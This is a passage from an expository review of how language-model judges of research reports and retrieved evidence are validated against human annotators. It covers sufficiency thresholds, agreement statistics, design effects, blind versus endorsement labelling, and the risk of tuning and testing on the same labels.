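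Hu and colleagues audited all 135 MexRegQA items for which the search had returned text above a similarity threshold. An AI agent decided whether the text for each item contained all, some or none of the essential facts in the reference answer. The text contained all of them for 98 items, some for 13 and none for 22. Hu and colleagues set the remaining two items aside as defective. A search that finds similar text therefore often fails to find the full answer.

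The agents had to quote the passages they relied on, and software confirmed that every quotation appeared in the retrieved text. Other agents tried to overturn the verdicts of "some" or "none" from the main sweep, and failed in all 22 cases. These checks are useful, but a genuine quotation can still be too weak to support an answer. The agents could also see which models had answered correctly, which may have biased them toward attributing models' failures to the evidence.

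No person independently validated the labels, and there was no second human rater. One coauthor rated 40 model answers, but against the reference answers, not the retrieved evidence. His ratings file included ratings for three items he said he had skipped, and he reported trouble understanding many of the questions. Hu and colleagues withdrew the file as evidence of human agreement.

### The threshold hidden in a yes-or-no verdict

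Two of the examples Joren and colleagues use to explain their definition show how much a judgement of sufficiency depends on where the threshold is set. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in, and the document says "Ali lives in Paris". They call this insufficient, because Ali might live in Paris, Texas. If the document adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, they call it sufficient, because it is now almost certain that Ali lives in France.

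Most people would think France very likely even if the document didn't mention the train. The label changes because "almost certain" meets the required level of confidence and "very likely" does not. An annotator who accepts the shorter document has understood it but requires less confidence.

Some software uses an explicit number as the threshold for sufficiency. Joren and colleagues also tested an older model that estimates the probability that a document entails a known answer. They counted a document as sufficient if this probability was above 0.05, because that cut-off gave the best balance of precision and recall on 115 labelled cases. They scored the model on the same cases, so its score is probably a little too high. With a cut-off of 0.5, they would have counted the same number of documents or fewer as sufficient. A prompted judge or a person who answers yes or no also applies a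 threshold, but the answer doesn't show what it is.

The right threshold depends on the cost of mistakes. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that a claim is true. If accepting a false claim costs a and rejecting a true one costs b, accepting has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × a < p × b, or equivalently p > a / (a + b)

If accepting a false claim is as bad as rejecting a true one, the evidence is sufficient when the probability p that the claim is true is at least 0.5. If accepting a false claim is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. Two annotators might both put p at 0.8, but one is choosing papers for a reading list and uses the first threshold, while the other is preparing medical advice and uses the second. They should give different labels, even though neither has misread the evidence.

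Nam and colleagues report a disagreement of this sort over an agent that answered a request using search results, without opening the city's own page of alerts. The human annotator and a GPT judge accepted this evidence, while judges based on Qwen and Gemini required the alerts page. Nam and colleagues attribute the split to different standards of evidence, and distinguish it from cases where a judge lacked visual details that were in the screenshots. An audit against this annotator's label counts the Qwen and Gemini judges as wrong, but with a stricter annotator it would have counted the GPT judge as wrong instead.

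Written guidelines can narrow these differences. For 50 of the EVIDENT tasks, two annotators independently listed the evidence a reliable answer would need, using shared guidelines. A third annotator found the lists equivalent for 48 tasks. People can therefore agree closely on what evidence an answer needs, even if they sometimes disagree about whether a particular source is good enough.

A difference in thresholds alone can noticeably lower agreement. In the running example, the annotator passed 65 of the 100 reports. If a second annotator ranked all 100 in the same order but passed 75, the two would disagree on ten reports, giving an agreement of 90% and a kappa of 0.76.

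If two graders differ only in their pass threshold, all their disagreements run in the same direction, which helps to identify the cause. In the running example, the judge passed 70 reports and the annotator passed 65. If only their thresholds differed, the judge would have passed the annotator's 65 and five more. Instead, it passed ten that the annotator failed and failed five that the annotator passed. A threshold difference may explain some of these disagreements, but the judge and the annotator must also have ranked some reports differently.

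Changing the threshold for sufficient evidence can also change a study's conclusions. On the 98 MexRegQA items whose evidence contained the full answer, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick got 97 right and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B got all 98, which is not a meaningful difference. When Hu and colleagues added the 13 items with partial evidence, the scores were 104 and 110 out of 111, and the difference became statistically significant (p = 0.03, without correction for the many comparisons in the study). AI agents decided which items' evidence contained all of the essential facts and which contained only some, so whether the two models appear to differ depends partly on those decisions.

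Joren and colleagues suggest that future judges could give a score instead of a binary label. A score would distinguish a near miss from a hopeless case, but someone would still have to choose a cut-off before acting on it. Adding categories has a similar drawback, since "full, partial or absent" has two boundaries to dispute instead of one, and the SciFact annotators often disagreed about finer distinctions. Some methods instead allow an item to have more than one defensible label.

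Researchers running an audit can at least put the threshold in writing. In the running example, they could define a sufficient report as one that a reader can act on without opening its sources, and ask the annotator to record what is missing from each report that fails. If the judge passes a report that the annotator failed for lacking a cost estimate, the researchers can check whether the judge missed the gap or treated the estimate as unnecessary.

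## How judges of research reports, replications and proposals have been tested

Studies that compare language-model judges with people have looked at single rubric items, scores for whole reports, and choices between reports. The judges do best on rubric items. Their results on whole reports are harder to interpret because people often disagree with each other about those, and many studies give no figure for how much.

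### Verdicts on single rubric items

OpenAI published an early test, JudgeEval, with *PaperBench* in April 2025. PaperBench's rubrics cover replications of 20 machine learning papers and contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items, such as whether the code implements a particular method or whether a result matches the one in the paper.

To build JudgeEval, the team took partial replications of five papers and graded the rubric items by hand. They then measured how well several models reproduced these grades, using the *F1 score*. For any one label, this is

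F1 = 2 × both / (2 × both + judge only + human only)

where "both" is the number of items that received the label from both the judge and the human. In the running example, F1 is 120/135 = 0.89 for "sufficient" and 50/65 = 0.77 for "insufficient". The average of the two, called *macro-F1*, is 0.83.

The team's chosen judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, also scored 0.83, averaged over the papers, and cost $66 per paper. The larger o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830, and random guessing scored 0.49. The chosen judge did much better on items about results (0.94) than on items about code (0.72), probably because it could check results by comparing the output files with the paper, but had to judge whether code was correct by reading the source files, without logs or outputs.

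The team does not say how many experts graded each item, or how often two experts would have agreed. A chart of cost against accuracy shows a human expert with a perfect score, which the team assumed rather than measured. JudgeEval therefore can't show whether 0.83 is close to what a second expert would achieve.

The judge's error rate also seems to depend heavily on the work it is grading. In JudgeEval, o3-mini got 17% of items wrong. If it had wrongly passed 17% of the failing items in the main experiment, even a worthless replication would have scored about 17%. Yet it gave the weakest agent only 2.6% overall, and 5.1% on code items. It must have made far fewer false passes on that agent's work, probably because missing work is easy to recognise. An error rate measured on fairly good replications can therefore be badly wrong for poor ones, and vice versa.

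JudgeEval's models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later studies use newer ones. *Into the Unknown*, for example, uses a GPT-6 Astra judge, which also grades research that comes with code and execution logs. *DRBench Pro* (October 2026) documents its labels for rubric items in written reports much better than JudgeEval does.

DRBench Pro measures how much of a subject a report covers. A report passes a rubric item if it states a particular relationship between two things. In one example, a report on early computer games described randomly generated dungeons but failed an item because it didn't mention using preset "seeds" to generate large worlds.

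Ten annotators with PhD-level training took part. Two of them labelled each of 3,695 items, drawn from 12 reports, as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, without seeing each other's labels or the judges' verdicts. The two annotators' kappa was 0.84 before a third settled the disagreements by checking the relevant passages.

The researchers compared three judges with the final labels, first using all three categories and then counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied":

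| Judge | Macro-F1, three labels | Macro-F1, two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.806 | 0.893 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.718 | 0.840 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.630 | 0.865 |

All three judges score higher with two labels, although their verdicts don't change. If a person marked an item "partially satisfied" and the judge marked it "not satisfied", that counts as a mistake in the first column and a match in the second. DeepSeek gains enough to overtake Qwen. Someone choosing a judge from this table would first have to decide whether partial coverage matters for their purpose.

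The study's 3,695 labels give a less precise estimate than the same number of independent labels would. Items from the same report share a writer, a subject and a style, so a judge that misreads one may well misread others. The *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, accounts for this, where m is the number of items per report and ρ is the correlation between the judge's errors within a report. With 308 items per report and a correlation of only 0.02, the design effect is about 7, so the 3,695 labels would be as informative as about 520 independent ones. Adding reports would improve the estimate more than adding items from the same 12.

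### Scores for whole reports

A judge can be right about most items and still produce a score that experts disagree with, because the score also depends on how the items are combined. DRBench Pro tested the agreement between scores and experts separately, on 72 reports. Six AI systems each wrote one report on each of 12 questions. For each question, the same three annotators rated all six reports from 1 to 10 on breadth, depth and overall quality. They didn't know which system had written a report, what score it had received or how the other annotators had rated it.

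The researchers kept the judge's item verdicts fixed and tried several formulas for combining them. Counting the satisfied items gave a rank correlation of 0.60 with the experts' average for overall quality, while the benchmark's own formula gave 0.83. That formula arranges the items in a tree and gives more credit to a report that follows a line of connected facts than to one that mentions the same number of scattered facts.

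Each correlation compares only six reports at a time, which makes the result easier to picture with another measure, *Kendall's tau*. If there are no ties, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Six reports make 15 pairs. The benchmark's formula had an average tau of 0.70 to 0.75, depending on which quality was rated, so it ordered about two of the 15 pairs differently from the experts. The study gives no comparable figure for agreement between experts, so it is unclear whether two pairs is a serious shortfall or as close as anyone could get.

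Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, do give such a figure. Their benchmark has 50 report-writing tasks in 13 fields and a fixed rubric of 101 items, each scored from 1 to 10. For the validation, they collected two independent ratings of each of 45 reports from experts in the report's subject. They then tested five language models as judges, adding to the prompt in stages. The table shows the average for the five judges:

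| What the judge received | Pearson correlation with experts | Spearman correlation with experts | Pairwise agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall grade | 0.63 | 0.59 | 68% |
| Also the main dimensions of quality | 0.66 | 0.62 | 77% |
| Also the detailed rubric | 0.64 | 0.59 | 76% |
| Also expert guidance on the task | 0.73 | 0.71 | 84% |
| *One expert compared with another* | *0.81* | *0.74* | *79%* |

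Guidance in which an expert listed what a good report on that particular question should contain helped the judges, but the detailed rubric alone did not. The guidance also made the judges more consistent with each other. Krippendorff's alpha among the five judges was 0.46 when they graded freely, 0.33 with the detailed rubric and 0.55 with the guidance. Models apparently have more points to differ on when they apply a long list of general criteria than when they look for specific expected facts.

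The judge with the best result needed a human expert to write guidance for each task and a second expert to review it. Someone who used the same judge on new questions without writing new guidance should expect results closer to those in the third row.

The judges score lower than the experts on both correlations and higher on pairwise agreement, but with 45 reports, none of these differences is clear. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.73 runs from about 0.56 to 0.84, which includes the experts' 0.81.

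A close match in average scores can also be weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to score 120 reports, all written by Alibaba's Qwen DeepResearch. On a scale from 0 to 4, the judge's score differed from the experts' average by a mean of 0.72 for quality and 0.31 for redundancy (how much a report repeats itself). The mean difference for factual support, which had a two-point range, was 0.29.

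Fan and colleagues call these gaps small but give no baseline to compare them with. If the experts gave nearly every report about 3.5, a program that always answered 3.5 would also have a small gap, without reading anything. The quality gap is also larger than the differences the judge later found among four commercial systems, whose average scores for overall quality ranged from 2.93 to 3.54. Averaging over 100 reports per system removes much of the random error, but not a consistent preference for one system's style, which labels on Qwen's reports alone could not have revealed. The judge rated Qwen highest for overall quality, and several of the paper's authors work at Alibaba, which develops Qwen. None of this shows that the ranking is wrong.

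The validation in *Deep FinResearch Bench* has a similar gap. Haque and colleagues took 32 AI-written investment reports, four for each of eight companies. Eight finance experts graded them using the same guidance as the judges, with at least two experts per report. The researchers then calculated how often the judge and the experts agreed about pairs of reports:

| Judge | Pairwise agreement | Pearson correlation |
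|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 0.16 |

GPT-5 is far ahead of Gemini in the first column but only slightly ahead in the second. The scale has only four steps, so tied grades may be part of the reason. For reports by Perplexity's agent, Sonnet's agreement with the experts was 0% and its correlation is blank. A correlation is undefined when one set of grades never varies, so Sonnet probably gave all of these reports the same grade. A judge that gives most reports the same grade can do very badly when reports are compared in pairs, even if each of its grades is only one step off.

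Haque and colleagues used GPT-5 as their judge from then on, including for reports by professional analysts. It gave one firm's analysts an average of 2.84 out of 4 and the best AI agent 2.31, and this comparison is one of the paper's main findings. But all 32 reports in the validation came from AI agents, so the experts' labels show only how well GPT-5 grades AI-written reports. It may grade human-written reports more generously or more harshly.

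### Choosing between reports, and between ideas

Ranking reports avoids the problem that people differ in where they put the top and bottom of a scale. Fan and colleagues ran a second test of this kind. They had different language models write three reports on each of their 120 questions, asked experts to rank them, and compared the experts' rankings with the judge's. They reported an "exact match accuracy" of 61.11%.

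It isn't clear what this percentage measures. If it is the share of the 120 rankings that the judge matched in full, 61% is a good result, because three reports can be ranked in six ways and guessing would match the whole ranking 17% of the time. But 61.11% of 120 is 73.3, which is not a whole number, while 220 of the 360 reports is 61.11%. The figure may therefore be the share of reports that the judge put in the same position as the experts did. Guessing would get 33% on that measure, so the result would be less impressive.

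*The Alien Space of Science* compares a judge with individual experts, and the experts with each other. It proposes a way to find research ideas that make sense but that existing researchers are unlikely to think of. The researchers took ten ideas from each of four methods: their own, Claude, Gemini and random selection. An automated system then tried to turn these 40 ideas into small research projects with written reports, and a GPT-5.5 judge compared the finished reports in pairs.

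To check the judge, the researchers recruited 50 people online, all with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one of ten pairs of reports using the judge's criteria, without knowing which method had produced the ideas, and five people compared each pair. The judge's choices matched 68% of the individual choices, while two people who compared the same pair agreed with each other 58% of the time. The judge matched the majority choice on eight of the ten pairs.

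Unlike some of the comparisons described earlier, this one is fair in design, because both percentages measure agreement with one person at a time. But the sample is small. The 95% interval for the judge's 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so the judge may agree with an expert no more often than another expert does. Coin tosses would match the majority on at least eight of ten pairs about 5% of the time.

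The experts' 58% agreement is also a weak standard to match, since two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. Their disagreement limits how well any judge could have done. Five experts form ten pairs, so the ten comparisons give 100 pairs of choices, of which 58 agreed. Given the vote splits that could produce this total, a judge that always sided with the majority would have matched only 72% to 78% of individual choices. The actual judge's 68% is not far below that. The study therefore suggests that the judge has roughly the same taste as these experts, although the experts often disagreed with each other.

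Evidence about judging bare proposals, before anyone has carried out the research, is even more limited. The same researchers also had the judge compare the 200 original ideas, but the check with 50 people covered only finished reports. Ten people with postgraduate degrees rated 40 ideas without knowing their source, but each idea received just one rating. Of the four methods, selection by Google's Gemini received the lowest average rating from these people, below putting ideas together at random. The judge ranked Gemini second, almost level with the winner. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the people rated overall quality and the judge looked for originality that still made sense, but they show that a judge tested on reports still needs a separate test on proposals.

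### Endorsing a grade is not the same as giving one

In each of the report studies above that give agreement between a judge and people as a percentage, the highest figure is between 68% and 84%, except in the study by Fan and colleagues. *A Tale of Two Graphs* reports a much higher 97.5%, but its annotators were approving scores that the judge had already given and explained.

One reason the figures aren't comparable is that a person can find several scores reasonable. Suppose an annotator would give a report 7 out of 10 but would endorse any score from 6 to 8, and allows the same one-point difference on every report. If the judge's score equals the annotator's on 40% of reports and is one point away on another 45%, the same judge has an endorsement rate of 85% and an exact agreement rate of 40%.

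Seeing the grade can also change the annotator's mind. In the running example, the annotator worked blind and disagreed with the judge on 15 of 100 reports. If the annotator had read the judge's reasoning first and accepted it in ten of those cases, agreement would have been 95% instead of 85%. Some of the ten changes might be improvements, for instance if the judge noticed that the annotator had misread a table. In others, the annotator may have deferred to a confident but wrong explanation. We can't tell these cases apart from the 95% alone, because nobody recorded what the annotator would have decided independently. TREC, a long-running series of tests of text-search systems, has compared labels that people gave with and without seeing the judge's verdict.

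Endorsement also has no natural baseline. Someone who chooses between two reports by tossing a coin will agree with the judge half the time, while someone who approves every score without reading the report will always agree. Researchers could test for this kind of automatic approval by secretly changing some of the scores. If annotators accepted 97.5% of the real scores but only 20% of those moved by three points, their approval would be some evidence that the real scores were reasonable. It would be very little evidence if they also accepted 90% of the altered scores.

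Without such a check, the 2.5% of scores that the annotators rejected are more informative than the scores they accepted, because the annotators rejected them even after reading the case for each one. Rejections are also more informative than acceptances in an audit by one annotator who can see the judge's verdicts.

Endorsement is still useful for some purposes. It takes less time than grading from scratch and can expose a judge that gives absurd reasons or misunderstands its instructions. It also matches how some people will use a judge, reading its explanation and deciding whether to accept the grade. But for that use, it is important to know whether people notice when the judge is wrong, and a study can test this only if it includes wrong grades.

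### What agreement on items says about scores and rankings

The table below lists the blind or independent comparisons and leaves out endorsement. A dash marks a result that has no figure for agreement between people.

| Study | What people graded | People per item | Judge compared with people | People compared with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PaperBench* | Rubric items for replications of 5 papers | Not stated | F1 0.83 | – |
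| *DRBench Pro* | 3,695 rubric items from 12 reports | 2, and a third for disagreements | Macro-F1 0.89 | Kappa 0.84 |
| *DRBench Pro* | 72 reports | 3 | Spearman 0.78 to 0.83 | – |
| Han and colleagues | 45 reports | 2 | Pearson 0.73 | Pearson 0.81 |
| Fan and colleagues | 120 reports | 3 | Average gap of 0.72 on a 0–4 quality scale | – |
| Haque and colleagues | 32 reports | At least 2 | 80% of pairs | – |
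| *The Alien Space of Science* | 10 pairs of reports | 5 | 68% of choices | 58% of choices |

The rows use different measures, so the fourth column can't be used to rank the judges. The last column suggests a pattern. People agreed closely on whether a report contains a particular fact, fairly well on how good a report is, and only slightly more often than chance on which of two AI-written studies is better. The choice of reports could explain part of this, since even excellent experts will disagree when the two reports in a pair are about equally good. But the pattern also fits the last section, where the SciFact annotators agreed on clear questions and disagreed on matters of degree.

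Labels are most reliable for specific items, but readers usually need to know whether the whole report is good enough. DRBench Pro is the only study in the table that tested both, and its 0.60 for a simple count of items shows how unreliable such a count can be as a judgment of the whole report. In the running example, a judge might correctly find that a report meets 18 of 20 requirements and then pass it, even though one of the two missing items is the cost estimate the reader needed.

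A judge can rank reports correctly and still pass too many of them, as in the earlier example of two graders whose scores had a rank correlation of 1. None of the whole-report results in the table directly tests a pass-or-fail decision. Someone who wants to know how often a judge passes insufficient reports would need pass-or-fail labels, even if the judge had done well in all of these studies.

### Tuning and testing on the same labels

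Many of these studies used their human labels twice, first to choose or improve the judge and then to report how good it was. Fan and colleagues did this most directly, rewriting the judge's prompt by hand until its scores on the 120 reports came close to the experts' averages. The gaps they published are for those same reports. Haque and colleagues picked the best of three judges and reported its agreement on the labels they had used to pick it. DRBench Pro used one set of labels to choose both the judge and the two-label scale.

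This makes a judge look better than it is, even if everyone involved is careful. Suppose three judges would each agree with the annotator 85% of the time in the long run. On any particular 100 reports, one will be a little lucky and another a little unlucky. The standard deviation of each result is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 3.6 percentage points

If the three judges make their mistakes independently, the best result will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above 85%, or about 88%. With ten judges it will be about 90.5%. The researchers would then report this higher number for a judge whose true figure is 85%.

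In practice, the inflation is often smaller, because judges tend to make mistakes on the same reports and two versions of a prompt usually give similar verdicts. It also depends on why the researchers chose a particular judge. The PaperBench team chose o3-mini because it was cheap, although o1 had scored slightly higher, so luck had little to do with the choice. In Haque and colleagues' study, GPT-5 led by 26 percentage points, too much for luck to be a likely explanation, so it was probably the best of the three, even if its 80% is a little too high.

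Repeatedly rewriting a prompt is riskier, because a researcher can try any number of versions and each change responds to particular mistakes. A researcher might notice that the judge is too generous to reports with many tables and add a warning about tables. If the experts disliked those tables for some other reason, the warning will improve the judge's agreement with the experts on these reports but make it worse on others.

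Fan and colleagues' ranking test partly addresses this, because it used new reports, but they answered the same 120 questions, so the test can't show whether the prompt works as well on other subjects. It also didn't measure the gap between the judge's scores and the experts', so there is no figure for that gap on reports not used in the tuning.

The usual remedy is to set some labels aside before tuning begins. In the running example, the researchers could use 50 of the 100 labelled reports to improve the prompt and the other 50 for a final test. The result would be less precise, since the 95% interval for an agreement of 85% would run from about 73% to 92%, compared with 77% to 91% for all 100 reports. To restore the original precision, the researchers would have to label 50 more reports, which would take about 500 hours of reading. The reports set aside should also cover different questions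 and, if possible, different AI systems from those used for tuning. If the researchers look at the results and then change the prompt again, they will need new labels for the next test.

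## What an audit by one annotator establishes

In the running example, the judge and the annotator gave the same verdict on 85 of 100 reports. It is tempting to conclude that about 85% of the judge's verdicts on all 1,000 reports are right. That conclusion relies on six premises:

1. The 100 reports represent the 1,000.
2. The annotator labelled them blind.
3. The annotator applied the rubric consistently.
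4. Other qualified people would have given the same labels.
5. The labels are correct.
6. The agreement holds in every subgroup of reports that matters.

Strictly speaking, a representative sample and correct labels would be enough to support the overall figure. But nobody can look up whether a report is sufficient, so the labels have to be defended indirectly, by showing that the annotator worked blind, was consistent, and gave the labels that other qualified people would give. The premise about subgroups matters when someone uses the judge on a particular kind of report.

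Researchers can draw the sample at random to make it representative, and hide the judge's verdicts to keep the annotator blind to them. They can use the audit's counts to test subgroups that are large enough, and the annotator can check their own consistency by relabelling some reports. But one person's labels, however many there are, can't show whether other people would agree, and they provide little evidence that they are correct.

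### What a small audit does well

Some faults in a judge are so large that the annotator's own errors hardly matter. If a mistake in the prompt made the judge reverse every verdict, it would match the annotator on 15 of the 100 reports instead of 85, and ordinary carelessness by the annotator would not explain that. A judge that passed everything would be just as easy to catch, because the annotator would expect to find about seven insufficient reports in a random sample of 20, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 5,500. For short outputs, a check of this size takes little time. AI Evals FAQ's *What's a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (2025) recommends spending 30 minutes on 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change, with one domain expert deciding what counts as good.

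One annotator's labels can also show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answer questions with claims that cited YouTube videos. Three judges then decided whether each video's transcript, title and description supported the claim. One annotator labelled 102 claims and a second labelled 101 others. Grok 4.1 Fast was lenient by the first annotator's labels, passing 14 claims that the annotator rejected and failing 6 that the annotator accepted. For the second annotator, the counts were 7 and 3. GPT-5.2 was too strict by both annotators' labels. The second annotator's ten disagreements with Grok would be weak evidence on their own, but the first annotator's labels also showed that Grok was lenient.

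An audit can also show where a model's mistakes are concentrated, if the annotator looks beyond the items the model flagged. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, used a language model to match each piece of a Chinese output to the English words it came from. An annotator fluent in both languages checked every piece of the output in 50 examples, because checking only the proposed matches wouldn't have revealed the ones the model missed. About 67% of the proposed matches were right, and the model found 87% or 89% of the matches it should have (the paper gives both figures). One of its main mistakes was matching commentary that didn't translate anything in the source, which is specific enough for a developer to fix.

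The same applies to a judge that lists the unsupported claims in a report. An annotator who checks only the list can find false alarms but not the unsupported claims that the judge missed.

The running example's audit also gives a sound estimate of how often the judge agrees with this particular annotator, which is a narrower measure than accuracy. The judge would probably match the annotator on 77% to 91% of all 1,000 reports. That estimate needs only a random sample and blind labels, and it would hold even if the annotator were wrong about many of the reports. In *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis*, Capozzi and Helbing (2026) similarly limited their use of a judge's scores. After comparing 40 of the scores with manual labels (weighted kappa 0.70), they used the scores to compare systems but did not treat them as the truth about any answer.

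### Why 2,880 decisions can amount to a few hundred

*ATOD* (Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger audit. The benchmark contains 1,000 artificial conversations in which an assistant handles several requests at once, such as booking a flight and a haircut. A judge decided whether each request was open, completed or abandoned as the conversation went on, which requests depended on others, and whether the assistant's unprompted suggestions were useful. One author reviewed 2,880 of these decisions, from 100 conversations, and accepted 94.0%.

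The 95% interval would run from 93.1% to 94.8% if the decisions were independent, but errors in the same conversation tend to occur together. In one of the benchmark's conversations, the user asks for a flight from Boston to San Francisco and then changes the destination to Chicago, so the reference annotation marks the San Francisco request as abandoned. Four turns later, the user asks the assistant to keep checking San Francisco flights. A judge that considers the request open again may differ from the annotator at every later turn, so one difference in interpretation can produce several disagreements. A single misreading by the annotator can also cause errors at several turns.

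The author rejected about 172 decisions. These might have been spread across the conversations, with one or two in each, or the judge might have got everything wrong in six conversations and everything right in the other 94. In the second case, the audit effectively observed six failures in 100, and the interval runs from 88% to 97%. The truth is probably between these extremes. If errors in the same conversation had a correlation of 0.2, the 2,880 decisions would be equivalent to about 440 independent ones, by the design-effect formula from the last section.

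Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole conversations. They draw 100 of the audited conversations with replacement, keep every decision from each, and recalculate the agreement. After they repeat this a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. Zhang and colleagues published their 94.0% agreement without a confidence interval.

Taking six decisions from each of 480 conversations would also have helped. With the same correlation, those decisions would be worth about 1,440 independent ones, but the annotator would have had to read nearly five times as many conversations. That much extra reading is hard to justify when each item is a research report that takes ten hours to read.

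### Annotators who see the judge's answer

The author who checked ATOD saw each of the judge's decisions and marked whether it was acceptable. The 94.0% is the share the author accepted, and a blind audit might have given a lower figure. The author also consulted reference annotations written by Claude Sonnet 4, the same model that served as the judge. If the model misread a conversation in the same way both times, the reference would have seemed to confirm the judge's mistake. An author had already screened those annotations for obvious defects, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

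*AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of labelling. The benchmark tests whether AI systems can find the passages needed to answer questions about the work of five Chinese writers. One annotator independently scored 200 answers on the judge's scale of 0 to 3. With 2 and 3 counted as correct, the annotator and the judge agreed on 82.0% of the answers. The weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.71. For the judge's verdicts on evidence, the annotator only had to agree or disagree. The annotator accepted 91.2% of 1,000 verdicts on whether a system had found a required passage, and 88.4% of 1,000 on whether a retrieved passage was useful. One passage may be easier to judge than a whole answer, so the labelling method may not explain the whole gap, but these figures don't establish that the judge is better at checking evidence than at scoring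 answers.

Annotators often label with the judge's answer in view because it is quick. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* suggests having a model draft labels and reasons, which an expert then corrects. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who audit automated evaluations can start rubber-stamping them. It describes an alternative in which experts decide which facts an answer should contain and a model then looks for them, so the experts' standard is recorded before anyone sees a verdict.

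Some annotators disagree with automated answers even when they can see them. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, examined a million invented Korean personas published by NVIDIA. A rule-based program and three language models sorted the personas' job titles into official occupational groups, and Bae reviewed 757 of the titles with the automated answers visible. Bae agreed with each of the four on only 68% to 76% of titles and warned readers that these were not blind agreement rates. Someone simply approving the visible answers would not have disagreed so often.

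### Labelling the same reports twice

A project with only one expert can at least check whether that person is consistent. Chrome for Developers recommends that the expert relabel a random 10% of the items a week later, without looking at the original labels. If the two sets of labels don't match, the rubric may be too vague for even one person to apply reliably.

In the running example, that means rereading ten reports, which would take another 100 hours. If the annotator repeated nine of the ten labels, the 95% interval for self-agreement would run from 60% to 98%. If all ten matched, the interval would still extend down to 72%. Relabeling a tenth of a small audit is therefore enough to expose a very erratic annotator, but not to show that an annotator is reliable.

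Suppose the annotator slips at random on 5% of reports each time. The two labels match if the annotator slips in neither round or in both:

0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

A self-agreement rate of about 90% therefore suggests a slip rate of about 5% per round rather than 10%. A judge that made no mistakes would match the first round of labels about 95% of the time, more often than the annotator's own second round does, so the self-agreement rate is not an upper limit for the judge. Chrome for Developers' claim that a judge can't be more aligned than the people who built it does not hold for agreement with labels that contain random slips.

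If nearly all the changed labels go from sufficient to insufficient, the annotator has probably become stricter, perhaps after seeing several poor reports. Changes in both directions look more like slips. Reports from the beginning of the audit are the best ones to relabel when checking for a shift in the annotator's standard, since it has had the most time to change.

An annotator who spent ten hours on a report may well remember the verdict a week later, so a longer delay helps. But even a long delay won't reveal an error that the annotator makes every time. For example, an annotator who believes that a statistically insignificant result proves there is no effect will pass the same faulty report in both rounds.

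### High overall agreement and weak subgroups

ATOD's overall figure is an average in which the most common kind of decision counts for most:

| What the judge decided | Decisions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The status of a request | 1,850 | 94.2% |
| Whether one request depended on another | 650 | 96.8% |
| Whether the conversation supported an unprompted suggestion | 190 | 95.3% |
| Whether an unprompted suggestion was beneficial | 190 | 81.6% |

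The question in the last row, about benefit, accounts for 7% of the decisions and 20% of the rejections. It is also the most subjective of the four. On the benchmark as a whole, the judge found 62% of suggestions both supported and beneficial in the simpler conversations and 59% in the more complex ones. The annotator rejected nearly a fifth of the judge's verdicts on benefit, so it would be unwise to read much into this three-point gap. Zhang and colleagues are also cautious about this measure and don't base their main comparison of methods on it.

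Subgroup figures can also look better than they should. Patel and colleagues disabled parts of a language model and used a second judge to sort its wrong answers into three groups: incoherent, failed to retrieve information, and other. One author labelled 50 answers blind and matched the judge on 39 (78%, kappa 0.63). With so few answers, the confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from 65% to 87%.

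The reported agreement for the two main groups is 37 out of 40 answers, or 92.5%, which excludes every answer that either the author or the judge put in "other". Someone with only the judge's verdicts can't exclude the same answers, because they don't know which ones the author would have put in "other". The judge put 44 answers in the two main groups, and the author agreed with 37 of those verdicts (84%), which is the more useful figure for a reader of the judge's results. The author and the judge each put six answers in "other", but they had only two of those answers in common.

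In AuthTrace, the annotator accepted 88.4% of the judge's 1,000 verdicts on whether a retrieved passage was useful, but this figure combines positive and negative verdicts. The judge found only 2% to 20% of retrieved passages useful, depending on the system, so most of the verdicts were probably negative. If 100 were positive, the 116 verdicts that the annotator rejected could include all of them or none.

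The usual remedy is to label more of the rare cases. Yan, in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, recommends at least 50 to 100 failures in a sample of 200 or more. The running example has 35 insufficient reports, and dividing them by subject leaves too few in each group. If a fifth of the reports were medical, there would be about seven insufficient medical reports. Even if the judge caught all seven, the 95% interval for its specificity on medical reports would extend down to 65%.

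### Whether someone else would give the same labels

Before splitting up the work, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's two annotators tried out their labelling guide on 49 claims. They agreed on 87.8%, and the researchers considered this good enough to have one annotator per claim from then on. The interval for that figure is 76% to 94%. Even at 87.8%, two people disagree about one claim in eight, which is about as often as the judges disagreed with them:

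| Labels from | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator (102 claims) | 90.2% | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| Second annotator (101 claims) | 95.0% | 94.1% | 90.1% |

All three judges did better against the second annotator. Chance is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap for GPT-5.2, but the two annotators labelled different claims, and the first annotator's sample, which included the 49 from the trial, may have contained harder ones. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello think that GPT-5.2 applied its strict view of overstatement to borderline claims that the first annotator accepted. Both explanations could be partly right, and only labels from both annotators on the same claims could separate them.

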